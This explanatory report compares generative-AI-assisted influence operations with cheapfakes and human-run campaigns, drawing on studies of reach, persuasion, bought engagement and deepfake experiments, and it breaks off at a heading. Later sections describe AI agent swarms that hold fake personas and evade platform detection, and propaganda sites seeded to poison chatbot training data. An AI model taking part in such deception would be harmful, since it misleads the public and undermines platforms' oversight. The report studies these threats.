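# How much generative AI adds to deception compared with low-tech methods

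## What is being compared and what counts as an effect

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Governments and hired firms ran such operations long before generative AI. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Soviet Union spread the claim in the 1980s that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and how Russia's Internet Research Agency later ran social media accounts whose operators posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Circulating accurate news stories can also be an influence operation, because the deception may lie only in who is speaking and why.

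Generative AI refers to models trained on very large amounts of existing material to produce new, similar text, images, audio or video on request. People who run influence operations typically combine these models with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). This makes AI's contribution hard to isolate, because a campaign that succeeded with AI might have succeeded without it.

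### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and miscaptioned footage

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In March 2022, weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a poorly made deepfake circulated in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019), in *About That Pelosi Video*, reserve the word for highly realistic fakes, which would exclude the Zelensky clip. A *Snapshot Paper* (2019) on the British government's website uses it more broadly, for any picture or sound that advanced software has manipulated to change how a person, object or environment appears. The broader definition suits a comparison better because it counts failed attempts as well as convincing ones.

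The contrasting term, "cheapfake", comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report by Paris and Donovan for the research institute Data & Society. A cheapfake is deceptive media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, relabelling or simple editing. Paris and Donovan also include lookalikes, which need no software. They argued that people had manipulated recordings for decades and that successful deception had never depended on advanced technology.

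The standard example dates from the same year. On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at an event of the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Someone slowed the recording to about 75 per cent of its original speed, as The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* established, and apparently adjusted the pitch so that her voice would not drop. In the altered video she sounded drunk. One copy, on the Facebook page Politics WatchDog, had more than 1.4 million views and 32,000 shares by the time the Post wrote about it. A day after the speech President Trump tweeted a different clip of Pelosi, which somebody had made by cutting rather than slowing. It showed about 30 seconds of her stumbles from a 21-minute briefing, according to The Independent's *'Sexist' videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go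 viral*.

Miscaptioned footage is simpler still, because the pictures are genuine and only the stated time, place or meaning is false. Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) called this the easiest way to mislead people and gave the common example of old clips of missile strikes in Iraq presented as a new American or Russian attack in Syria.

Researchers define cheapfakes differently. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) treat miscaptioned video, which they call decontextualised, as separate from cheapfakes because the footage itself is unaltered. Paris and Donovan count it as a cheapfake, and this report uses their broader definition. A figure for cheapfakes therefore means little unless one knows whether it includes miscaptioned footage.

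Text has no equivalent pair of words, but the same contrast applies. The low-tech alternative to an AI-written post or article is a copied article, a machine translation or a comment by someone paid to write it.

### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is what an actor could achieve without AI. Uplift is the difference between that and what the same actor achieves with AI.

The most common mistake in choosing a baseline is to use none. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds shows that chatbots can persuade, but not that they persuade better than a canvasser or a television advertisement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the earlier research for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, and they tested chatbots against video appeals by real people, including campaign advertisements.

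Another mistake is to compare an AI-assisted operation with no operation at all. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues regard the effect as unusually easy to trace, since neither crowd would have gathered without the Agency. But the Agency used human staff and fake pages, so someone who did the same with a language model would have a large effect but possibly no uplift over the Agency's methods.

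The comparison should also be for the same actor, because actors differ in what they can do without AI. A ministry with two hundred salaried writers has a high baseline, while a lone enthusiast who doesn't know the target language has a very low one. The same model, used in the same way, can help the enthusiast a great deal but only reduce the ministry's wage bill.

### From making a fake to changing a mind

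Before a deceptive item does what its maker intended, six things have to happen:

1. Someone makes the content.
2. Someone distributes it, through accounts, pages, channels, advertisements or sympathetic media.
3. Real people see it. Followers that are themselves fake do not count.
4. Those people believe it, or at least absorb some of it.
5. The belief shifts an attitude or an act, such as an opinion of a politician, a vote or attendance at a protest.
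6. The shift lasts long enough to matter.

Other authors have drawn shorter versions of this chain. Chen and colleagues take theirs from the political scientist John Zaller, who split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They object that most research on AI persuasion examines only acceptance, because participants in laboratory studies are guaranteed to receive the message. Goldstein and colleagues list four conditions for a propagandist to succeed with a language model: the model must exist, the propagandist must have access to it, the propagandist must be able to spread the output, and the output must affect its target. AI directly affects how content is made, but whether it helps with the later steps is disputed.

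Belief is the least clear-cut of the six. Weikmann and colleagues distinguish judging a video credible from believing what it portrays. Following the communication scholars Andrew Chadwick and James Stanyer, they count deception as successful only when someone adopts a false belief. Credibility and belief can each occur without the other. A viewer may find a clip realistic but already know its claim is false. Another may suspect the clip and still come away thinking a little worse of the politician it shows, much as people pick up ideas about the world from films they know to be fiction.

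### A formula, with invented numbers

The chain reduces to a multiplication:

**total effect = items made × reach per item × persuasion effect per viewer**

Reach is the number of real people who see an item. The persuasion effect is the average change in belief or attitude that seeing it causes, usually given in percentage points. Researchers measure it by showing the item to one randomly chosen group and something unrelated to another, then comparing the groups' answers. An effect of 0.5 points means that, of every 1,000 people who see the item, about five more hold the intended view than would have otherwise. To measure how long the effect lasts, researchers ask again later. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked participants in one experiment immediately and again after five weeks.

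Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied the same logic to real material in a 2024 paper on Covid-19 vaccine stories. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they used survey experiments to estimate how far each of 13,206 links would lower people's intention to get vaccinated. They then combined each estimate with the number of Facebook users who had viewed the link, because the harm depended on both.

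As an example with invented numbers, suppose an operation without AI makes 100 posts, each post reaches 2,000 real people, and seeing a post moves opinion by 0.5 percentage points. That is 200,000 viewings and about 1,000 changed minds.

| Invented case | Items made | Reach per item | Persuasion effect | Minds changed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no AI | 100 | 2,000 | 0.5 points | 1,000 | – |
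| Tenfold output, reach per item holds steady | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 points | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Tenfold output, total attention fixed | 1,000 | 200 | 0.5 points | 1,000 | 0 |
| Same output, doubled persuasion effect | 100 | 2,000 | 1 point | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The two tenfold cases differ only in whether the audience grows. If each new post finds new viewers, ten times as many posts have ten times the effect. If the operation's followers have limited time to read, each post gets a tenth of the attention and the total effect stays the same. Actual operations presumably fall somewhere between. Doubling the persuasion effect doubles the total in either case, so with these numbers, tenfold output beats it as long as reach per item stays above 400, a fifth of where it started.

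Even with attention fixed, AI may save the operator money, which the operator can spend on distribution. For example, a baseline operation might spend $4,000 on writing and $6,000 on distribution. If AI makes the writing free, the operator moves that $4,000 to distribution, and viewings are proportional to distribution spending, then viewings rise by two-thirds and the operation changes about 1,670 minds instead of 1,000. This is real uplift, but it is limited by how much the operation previously spent on writing, so an operation that already spent nearly everything on distribution would gain almost nothing.

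Averages hide how unevenly reach is usually spread. A mean of 2,000 viewers per post may come from one post with nearly all the views and 99 with very few. Reach also depends on outside factors such as news coverage. Chesney and colleagues cite Twitter co-founder Biz Stone's statement that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the doctored Pelosi video before news outlets began reporting on it. An operator who cannot predict which post will spread widely has a reason to make more of them, which a calculation from averages misses. However, an operation often reaches the same people each time, and the tenth post on a theme probably influences a reader less than the first.

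The multiplication leaves out some effects. Goldstein and colleagues point out that some operations aim to distract people from other news by filling a conversation, and these succeed without persuading anyone. Fakes can also make people trust genuine recordings less. This creates the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake.

### Three claims about what AI adds

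People who say that AI makes influence operations more dangerous may mean any of three things: that it lets the same staff produce more posts, pictures and fake personas; that it makes each item more effective, through better arguments, more convincing pictures or messages tailored to the reader; or that it lets weaker actors run operations they could not have run before. Goldstein and colleagues forecast all three, under the headings of behaviour, content and actors, before most of the evidence existed.

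Each claim needs different evidence. A count of posts can support the claim about volume, but it doesn't indicate the total effect unless someone also measures whether the audience grew. To learn whether AI items persuade better, researchers have to compare AI and non-AI versions of a message on similar people. Testing the claim about weaker actors requires knowing who the operators are and what they could do before they used AI, which outsiders seldom know.

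AI's ability to write fluent, varied text can produce all three kinds of effect. Investigators have often caught foreign operators by a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error, and have caught whole campaigns by text pasted from one account to the next. Language models remove many of these clues. This mainly reduces costs for a state that could have hired native speakers, but it gives a small group without that option an ability it didn't have. If readers also find fluent posts more convincing, or platforms take longer to find and remove them, persuasion or reach increases too.

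Gains to weaker actors can also look larger than they are. In the invented example, a newcomer who would have changed 10 minds without AI now changes 1,000, a hundredfold increase. But the public faces one more operation the size of the established operator's. How much that matters depends on how many newcomers there are.

### Why use and realism are poor measures

Reports that an operation "used AI" describe how its content was made, not what happened once it was published. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments, and told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The institute's website relied on older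 methods, and investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copied from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI judged the audience small and placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale that rates an operation by how far its content spreads beyond its own accounts. That rating covers the AI-written posts and the plagiarised articles together, and it doesn't show how the campaign would have done if a person had written the posts.

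An item's realism is separate from its effect on the viewer. Asking people whether a video looks genuine yields a credibility score, which may or may not go with a false belief. Asking them whether a message is persuasive has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues note that perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks actual persuasion, and they criticise OpenAI for basing a 2024 risk rating of its o1 model mainly on such perceptions. The slowed Pelosi video was not especially realistic either, since anyone could compare it with C-SPAN's unaltered recording of the speech.

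Clicks, shares and comments are closer to the audience's response, but Goldstein and colleagues consider them inadequate measures of influence. The Politics WatchDog copy of the Pelosi clip drew 16,000 comments, including some that called her "drunk" and "a babbling mess". We can't tell from a comment count how many of those users formed a new opinion that day, as some may have, and how many had already disliked her for years, as others surely had, and welcomed a chance to criticize her.

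## The argument over what cheaper fakes would change

Researchers began arguing about AI and influence operations before there were many AI-assisted campaigns to study, so both sides started from what they knew about older ones, which generally had little success. Sceptics expect AI-assisted campaigns to have similar results, because they think people's attention and existing loyalties limit what propaganda can do. Others think older campaigns were limited mainly by how much work human staff could do, and that software will do more.

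### The record before AI

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users during the Agency's campaign before the 2016 US election. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and late October, and after the election asked whether and how they had voted. To reconstruct what each person could have seen, the researchers collected every post sent over eight months by the accounts in that person's feed, 1.2 billion posts across the sample, and used Twitter's own lists to identify the Agency's posts.

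By their estimate, about 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the Agency's posts. But 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. For posts from national news media, the top 1 per cent accounted for 24 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 of the Agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed held none of the Agency's posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the Agency mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

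The survey questioned the same people in April and again just before the vote, so the researchers could measure how each person's views changed. It asked about eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, and about how far apart the two candidates stood. Respondents with more of the Agency's posts in their feeds did not move closer to Trump's positions than others did, or come to see the candidates as further apart. The best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

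That counts as no detectable effect, but the interval is wide for an election in which Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. A survey of this size can rule out a large shift in votes but not a small one. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so Eady and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect. They could tell which posts were in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. The study also leaves out Facebook and the hacked emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

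Campaigns that are open about who they are also struggle to change votes. In a 2018 meta-analysis, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 randomised field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, rest much of their sceptical case on this research. They also cite a later experiment in which Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The advertisements had a small effect on turnout.

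Changing voters' minds in a general election is hard because most already support a party. In an October 2025 talk, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro acknowledged that small, short-term effects were possible on less prominent issues, according to a summary by the British security research centre CREST (*Disinformation*, 2025).

Covid-19 vaccines were a prominent issue but also a new one, and a single headline could change people's intentions. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, ran experiments with 18,725 people. One piece of misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. On Facebook, however, posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false drew only 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion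 views of vaccine-related links, as MIT Sloan reported. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine did an estimated 46 times as much harm, although each view did less. The most viewed was a mainstream outlet's story about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. Its headline implied that the vaccine was to blame, and it drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all flagged posts together. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the total effect of the unflagged material at about 2.3 percentage points, or roughly 3 million people. This assumes that people act on the intentions they state in a survey.

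These figures allow a rough test of what AI could add. If it had doubled the persuasion effect of every flagged post without changing the number of views, the unflagged stories would still have done 23 times as much harm. To close the gap by persuasion alone, each flagged post would have needed to move its viewers by about 69 points instead of 1.5, which is implausible. Closing it through reach would have taken around 370 million views, or about seven headlines as popular as the one about the doctor, which is a lot but possible. Facebook shows flagged posts to fewer people, which probably explains part of the gap, so someone producing falsehoods might gain more by avoiding the flag than by writing better.

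### What distribution costs

If reach matters this much, so does its price. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly buys fake engagement to see whether the platforms catch it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that in the 2025 round, €252 bought 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views for 126 non-political posts, at about a quarter of a cent each. On X, €10 bought 156,000 views. Four weeks later, 43 per cent of the fake engagement on X and 84 per cent on Instagram was still there.

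Fake views help a post reach real people only if looking popular attracts readers or leads the platform's recommendation algorithm to rank the post higher.

A separate test with advertisements came closer to buying an audience. The researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts, promoted AI-generated posts through them, and got 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130, or 63 cents per thousand views. If every view had come from a different person, and each had moved opinion by the 0.5 points of the invented example in the first section, €130 would have changed about 1,000 minds. That rate would have been very attractive to American campaigns, which spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 presidential election, by the figures Simon and Altay cite. Either most of these views were glances or the effect per view is far below half a point, and probably both are true.

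An operator without AI could therefore already buy the appearance of popularity, and even a sort of audience, for the price of a dinner, but that sum would not buy people who pay attention.

### The early worry

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues had few real cases to go on. Their firmest argument was about the cost of writing. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L_h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L_r* the number of AI-written posts a person can check in an hour, and *p* the share of AI-written posts that are good enough to use. A human-written post costs *w / L_h*. To get one usable AI post, someone has to check *1/p* posts on average, so it costs *w / (p × L_r)*, plus the cost of running the model, which is negligible for an operator who uses an existing one. AI is therefore cheaper whenever

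**L_r / L_h > 1 / p**

If one post in five is usable, AI saves money as long as a person can read five posts in the time it takes to write one. Goldstein and colleagues thought the models of 2022 could already meet that condition for unsophisticated campaigns. Models have improved so much since then that nearly all their short posts must be usable, and an operator may not bother to check them. This settles the argument about the cost of making items, but it doesn't change how many people see them.

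The rest of the forecast was more speculative. Goldstein and colleagues expected hired propaganda firms to gain an advantage, and operators to test messages on one platform before using them on others. They also thought chatbots might be used to persuade people one at a time. Some small trials suggested that outsiders could do similar things. One researcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and had it publish more than 30,000 new ones there. A medical student submitted comments by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Researchers also emailed 7,132 state legislators, using GPT-3 to write half of the messages and students to write the rest. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others there was no difference.

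They could also point to a past failure. Russian military intelligence ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists placed articles in real publications. An editor noticed that these journalists were plagiarising each other, began asking questions, and exposed the site. A language model could have written original articles for each of them.

They said they could not predict, among other things, when an easy-to-use tool for producing such text would become public. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, a few weeks before their report.

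### The sceptics' reply

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) published the best-known reply, *Misinformation reloaded?*, later that year. They called the fears about quantity, quality and personalisation overblown.

**Quantity.** Skeptics argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group reads most of them, and its members differ from other users in that they seek these stories out, often because they distrust institutions or feel strongly about a party. Anyone who wants a false story can already find one, and people have limited attention, so a larger supply would not create more readers.

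In the formula, total attention is fixed in this case, so the uplift is zero, but any new readers would make it positive. The 2016 data fit the demand argument imperfectly, because most of the Agency's posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, so the readers had not gone looking. On the other hand, the people who retweeted the posts presumably liked them and passed them on to followers with similar views, which would help explain why strong Republicans saw so many. Simon and Altay accept one exception, for subjects about which little information circulates, where AI-made content could have a stronger effect because it has less to compete with.

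Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that better-quality fakes would change much. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, and many propagandists don't bother. A polished fake can look less authentic than a crude one. Most people see hardly any misinformation, so they would not notice if it improved. Reliable news outlets can use AI too, and because reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to gain the advantage.

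The formula supports only part of this. A better message multiplies the effect of whatever reach an operation has, so low exposure makes the gain small in absolute terms but does not remove it. The figure of 20 to 100 is about whether falsehood could overtake reliable news across a whole society. An operator who wants to change 2,000 minds instead of 1,000 does not need to overtake reliable news.

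Simon and Altay's later argument about trust is stronger. A low-quality phone video that the BBC shares will have more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. If they are right, better fakes from unknown accounts would be only slightly more persuasive than crude ones.

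**Personalisation.** AI makes it cheap to write a different message for every voter. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that it does not make delivery cheaper, that political micro-targeting has had small effects, and that language models have little information about the person they are addressing. Each fully personalised message reaches one person, so personalisation can help only by making messages more persuasive. If tailoring raises the persuasion effect from 0.5 to 0.6 points, the operation's total effect rises by a fifth, provided it can still afford to reach the same people.

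The point about missing knowledge has held up least well. By 2025 Simon and Altay were reporting that chatbots had begun to remember their users, and that GPT-4 could guess a person's location and occupation from public Reddit posts. They now rely more on experiments in which tailored AI messages did no better than untailored ones. Propagandists have also been trying to gather personal data. *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Scaling Laws, discussed documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points to build psychological profiles. The documents are evidence of ambition, but they don't establish whether a profile makes anyone easier to persuade.

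The sceptics acknowledge that nearly all their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competing news media. In 2023 they also chose not to discuss chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, because they considered the possibility too speculative.

### Detection and newcomers

If AI makes operations harder to find, as forecast, it could also increase their reach, because an account that survives twice as long can publish twice as much and keep its followers. AI can remove clues in the language, and it can also give each account its own picture and posting hours, which hides the uniform behaviour that platforms look for.

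So far, some platforms have kept up with fake accounts. In the NATO centre's 2025 test, platforms removed an average of 50 per cent of the fake accounts within five weeks, up from 13 per cent in the 2024 test, though the rate ranged from 96 per cent on the Russian network VKontakte to 4 per cent on TikTok. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also bought the same fake engagement for AI-generated posts and for posts they had made by hand. It arrived faster for the AI posts on X and Instagram but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, so using AI did not consistently make posts easier or harder to detect. But these were cheap commercial bots, most of which promote cryptocurrency scams and other non-political material. A careful state operation with AI-written personas is harder to catch, and undetected operations do not appear in the statistics.

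Shapiro more clearly opposes the prediction that propagandists will become more numerous and varied. He said that foreign influence operations peaked in 2018, and that by 2023 only China and Russia were still starting new ones, as most states had turned to influencing their own citizens. He added that Russian operatives measure success in ways that exaggerate their impact. The decline in new operations suggests that the cost of writing was not what had kept other governments out. However, his count covers only states and ends just as good language models became widely available, so it can't show what firms, parties or individuals have done with them since.

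Weak actors may gain most in places where little research has been done. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, examine Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and restricted media already make claims hard to check. They expect hybrid operations first, in which local people supply contacts and local knowledge while a model handles translation and volume. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide, which limits direct reach. But the connected minority includes many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who pass on what they read to people offline. Models also handle many African languages less well than English, which may hinder both propagandists and the people trying to detect them. According to CREST's summary, Shapiro himself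 considers operations in conflict settings "almost completely unstudied", so the sceptics have the least evidence here.

### Agents that keep up a conversation

A language model that writes posts for a human operator takes over the work of typing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026, raises concerns about more independent systems. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to responses. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. They could join a community, win followers there over months, and test thousands of variants of a message.

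These authors also cite the 2016 Twitter findings, but they think the concentrated exposure and lack of effect illustrate how cost and pace limit an operation that relies on human staff, and that AI could lift those limits. The data fit this reading and the sceptics' reading equally well. More labour would surely have put more than four posts a day into people's feeds. But the estimates of attitude change come mostly from the few people with heavy exposure, whose attitudes did not shift, which suggests that more posts to the same people would have achieved nothing. Those people were also mostly strong Republicans, who had little room to move towards Trump. To get a different result, the operation would have had to reach a different audience, and nobody knows whether AI agents would be better at that than the Agency's staff were.

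Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also challenge the formula's assumption that every viewing is separate and equally effective. They argue that people adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe. Fifty apparently unconnected neighbours who each doubt an election result could then have more effect than one account that expresses the same doubt fifty times. If so, greater volume would also raise the persuasion effect, and ten times the output could produce more than ten times the result.

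Simon and Altay doubt that repetition would do much to persuade people. The tendency to believe repeated claims often disappears when people distrust the source, and 754 advertisements per voter had very little effect. The comparison with advertisements is imperfect, because voters know that an advertisement comes from a campaign, while a fake persona hides its origin. A better objection is that it takes effort to get people to engage. Chatbots have matched human persuaders in experiments, but the participants had no choice about being exposed to them. Outside the laboratory, someone has to get a stranger to start a conversation and continue it. Simon and Altay take this point from Chen and colleagues, who found ordinary campaign methods easier to scale.

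As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the first author of both this paper and the *Science* paper, is one of the people warning about such swarms. The *Science* paper also presented the harms it described as conditional on how platforms rank and moderate content.

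### Operations that do not need to persuade

Much of the sceptical evidence measures changes in attitudes and votes, so it would matter less if operators had other goals. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University study a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, and with colleagues they tracked its fabricated stories about Zelensky from social media into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce the research in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* by observing that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. The success of such a campaign depends on how many people search for a story or argue about it, not on the persuasion effect, so Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is not relevant to it. The sceptics' argument about finite attention still applies, since a story can become a topic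 only by displacing another.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues list other harms of this kind. Swarms could harass a journalist or a politician until the target withdraws from public life. Some operators might welcome exposure, because learning that many accounts are fake makes people suspicious of real ones. Eady and colleagues suspected something similar about 2016, when the Agency had no generative AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about the liar's dividend. Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017, and they think whether such a denial works depends more on partisanship and trust than on the state of the technology.

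Propaganda can now also reach people through chatbots, which was not possible in 2016. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites, copies articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think it is meant for the software that collects text for training language models. When Shapiro spoke in 2025, systematic tests had not found models consistently repeating Russian propaganda. On 20 October 2026, a probably AI-generated video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. One case can't show how often this happens, but it weakens the argument that AI can't make a source more credible, because a claim from an unknown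 account may reach readers as a chatbot's answer. The size of this effect depends on how much people trust chatbots about politics. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, 27 per cent trusted them about politics and 7 per cent used them for political news, though both figures have probably risen.

Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast with Goldstein, returned to the subject in October 2026. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to mass-produce articles. The formula doesn't account for drafting doctrine, which might improve every later step or none. In the article's summary, DiResta accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns,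 but leaves open whether they influence public opinion, which is still disputed nearly four years after the forecast.

### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect operations to use AI and to publish more. They disagree about what happens next, mostly over things that researchers can observe.

| What to look at | If attention and loyalty set the limit | If human labour set the limit |
|---|---|---|
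| An operation that adopts AI and publishes more | Total real views barely change | Total real views rise with output |
| AI-written messages against competent human ones | About equally persuasive | More persuasive, above all in conversation |
| Deepfakes against cheapfakes | Similar effect on belief | Deepfakes mislead more people |
| Who runs operations | Mostly the states and firms that did so before | Many newcomers, working in more languages |
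| How far operations spread | Nearly all stay within their own accounts | More of them reach the wider public |
| Elections | Crude fakes and real politicians' falsehoods still matter most | AI-made material changes what voters believe or discuss |

Some evidence that looks decisive would not settle the argument. If AI-made fakes replaced slowed videos and old photographs, that alone would not refute the sceptics. Simon and Altay expect some replacement, because a convincing deepfake now takes minutes to make and operators have less reason to settle for a crude edit. They dispute only that the replacement would persuade more people. Likewise, a survey that found no change in votes would not answer Warren and Linvill, who measure what people search for.

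The sceptics currently have the most to explain on spread. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated two campaigns, which it tied to Iran and Russia, at 4 and 5 out of 6, its first ratings that high. Whether this counts as uplift depends on how much of the spread was due to AI and how much to the news outlets that published the material.

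## Experiments comparing deepfakes with cheapfakes and text

The prediction that deepfakes mislead more people than cheapfakes do is easier to test than most other disputed predictions, because researchers can tell different people the same lie in different forms. They usually invent a damaging remark by a politician and present it as a deepfake, a cheapfake, genuine footage with a false caption, an audio clip or plain text. They randomly assign each participant to one version or to a control group, which sees a genuine clip or nothing on the subject. Participants then rate the item's credibility, say whether they think the claim is true, and give their opinion of the politician.

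Because participants are randomly assigned to groups, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from what they saw. The difference between the deepfake group and the cheapfake or text group is the uplift. Many experiments compare deepfakes only with a control group, so they can show that a deepfake does harm but not that it does more harm than older methods.

Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If one group scores 0.3 standard deviations above another, its average member scores higher than about 62 per cent of the other group.

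### One claim about von der Leyen, faked three ways

In spring 2023, Weikmann and colleagues showed each of 802 Austrian adults one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used a real Vatican News interview in which she discussed the importance of Christian values in Europe. The control group saw the clip with an accurate caption. Another group saw the same clip with a caption falsely claiming she had admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. For the cheapfake, the researchers kept the false caption and spliced in audio from her other interviews, so that she said in her own voice that Christian refugees were welcome. For the deepfake, a professional imitator recorded an invented statement, and the researchers used the app Reface to match von der Leyen's lips to it.

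The table shows, in standard deviations, how each fake changed people's answers compared with the accurately captioned clip. The two smaller figures in the last column were calculated from the group averages that Weikmann and colleagues published. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Version | Credibility of the clip | Belief in the false claim | Opinion of von der Leyen |
|---|---|---|---|
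| Genuine clip, false caption | −0.26 | +0.23 | −0.12 |
| Cheapfake | −0.31* | +0.44* | −0.18 |
| Deepfake | −0.63* | +0.30* | −0.30* |

People found the deepfake much less credible than the other two fakes, but those who saw it believed about as strongly as those who saw the cheapfake that von der Leyen wanted to give Christian refugees preference. Weikmann and colleagues also tested whether perceived credibility explained the change in belief, and found no sign that it did. The groups did not differ in their answers to three broader questions about EU politicians and EU rules, so the fakes changed beliefs only about the person they showed.

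The deepfake was therefore no more convincing than the cheapfake in this experiment, and the best estimate is that it was slightly less convincing. It was the only fake that lowered people's opinion of von der Leyen by more than chance would explain, but there is no good evidence that it harmed her reputation more than the cheapfake did. The deepfake group's average opinion was only 0.21 points below the cheapfake group's on a seven-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With about 200 people per group, the experiment would often miss a true difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations, so either kind of fake could still have a modest advantage.

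The cheapfake used her real voice, an advantage it would have kept even against a deepfake with better lip-sync. An editor with enough genuine recordings can often assemble a damaging sentence without fabricating any audio.

In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam showed people political cheapfakes in one experiment and deepfakes in another, with similar anti-immigration messages. Participants found neither kind of video more credible than the same disinformation as text. The deepfakes also seemed less credible to participants than the cheapfakes, but this result is weaker because it compares people from two separate experiments.

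Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart then tested footage presented out of context in two experiments with 874 and 733 people, reported in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025). Edited video was no more credible than a picture or text with the same message. Disinformation in general could lower support for the politician it attacked. The cheapfakes misled people when other users appeared to endorse them, and video did not strengthen this effect. If bought endorsements work as well as the ones in the experiment, an operator would do better to spend money on them than on more realistic video. The NATO centre's purchases of fake likes and comments suggest that such endorsements are cheap.

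### An invented scandal in a news feed

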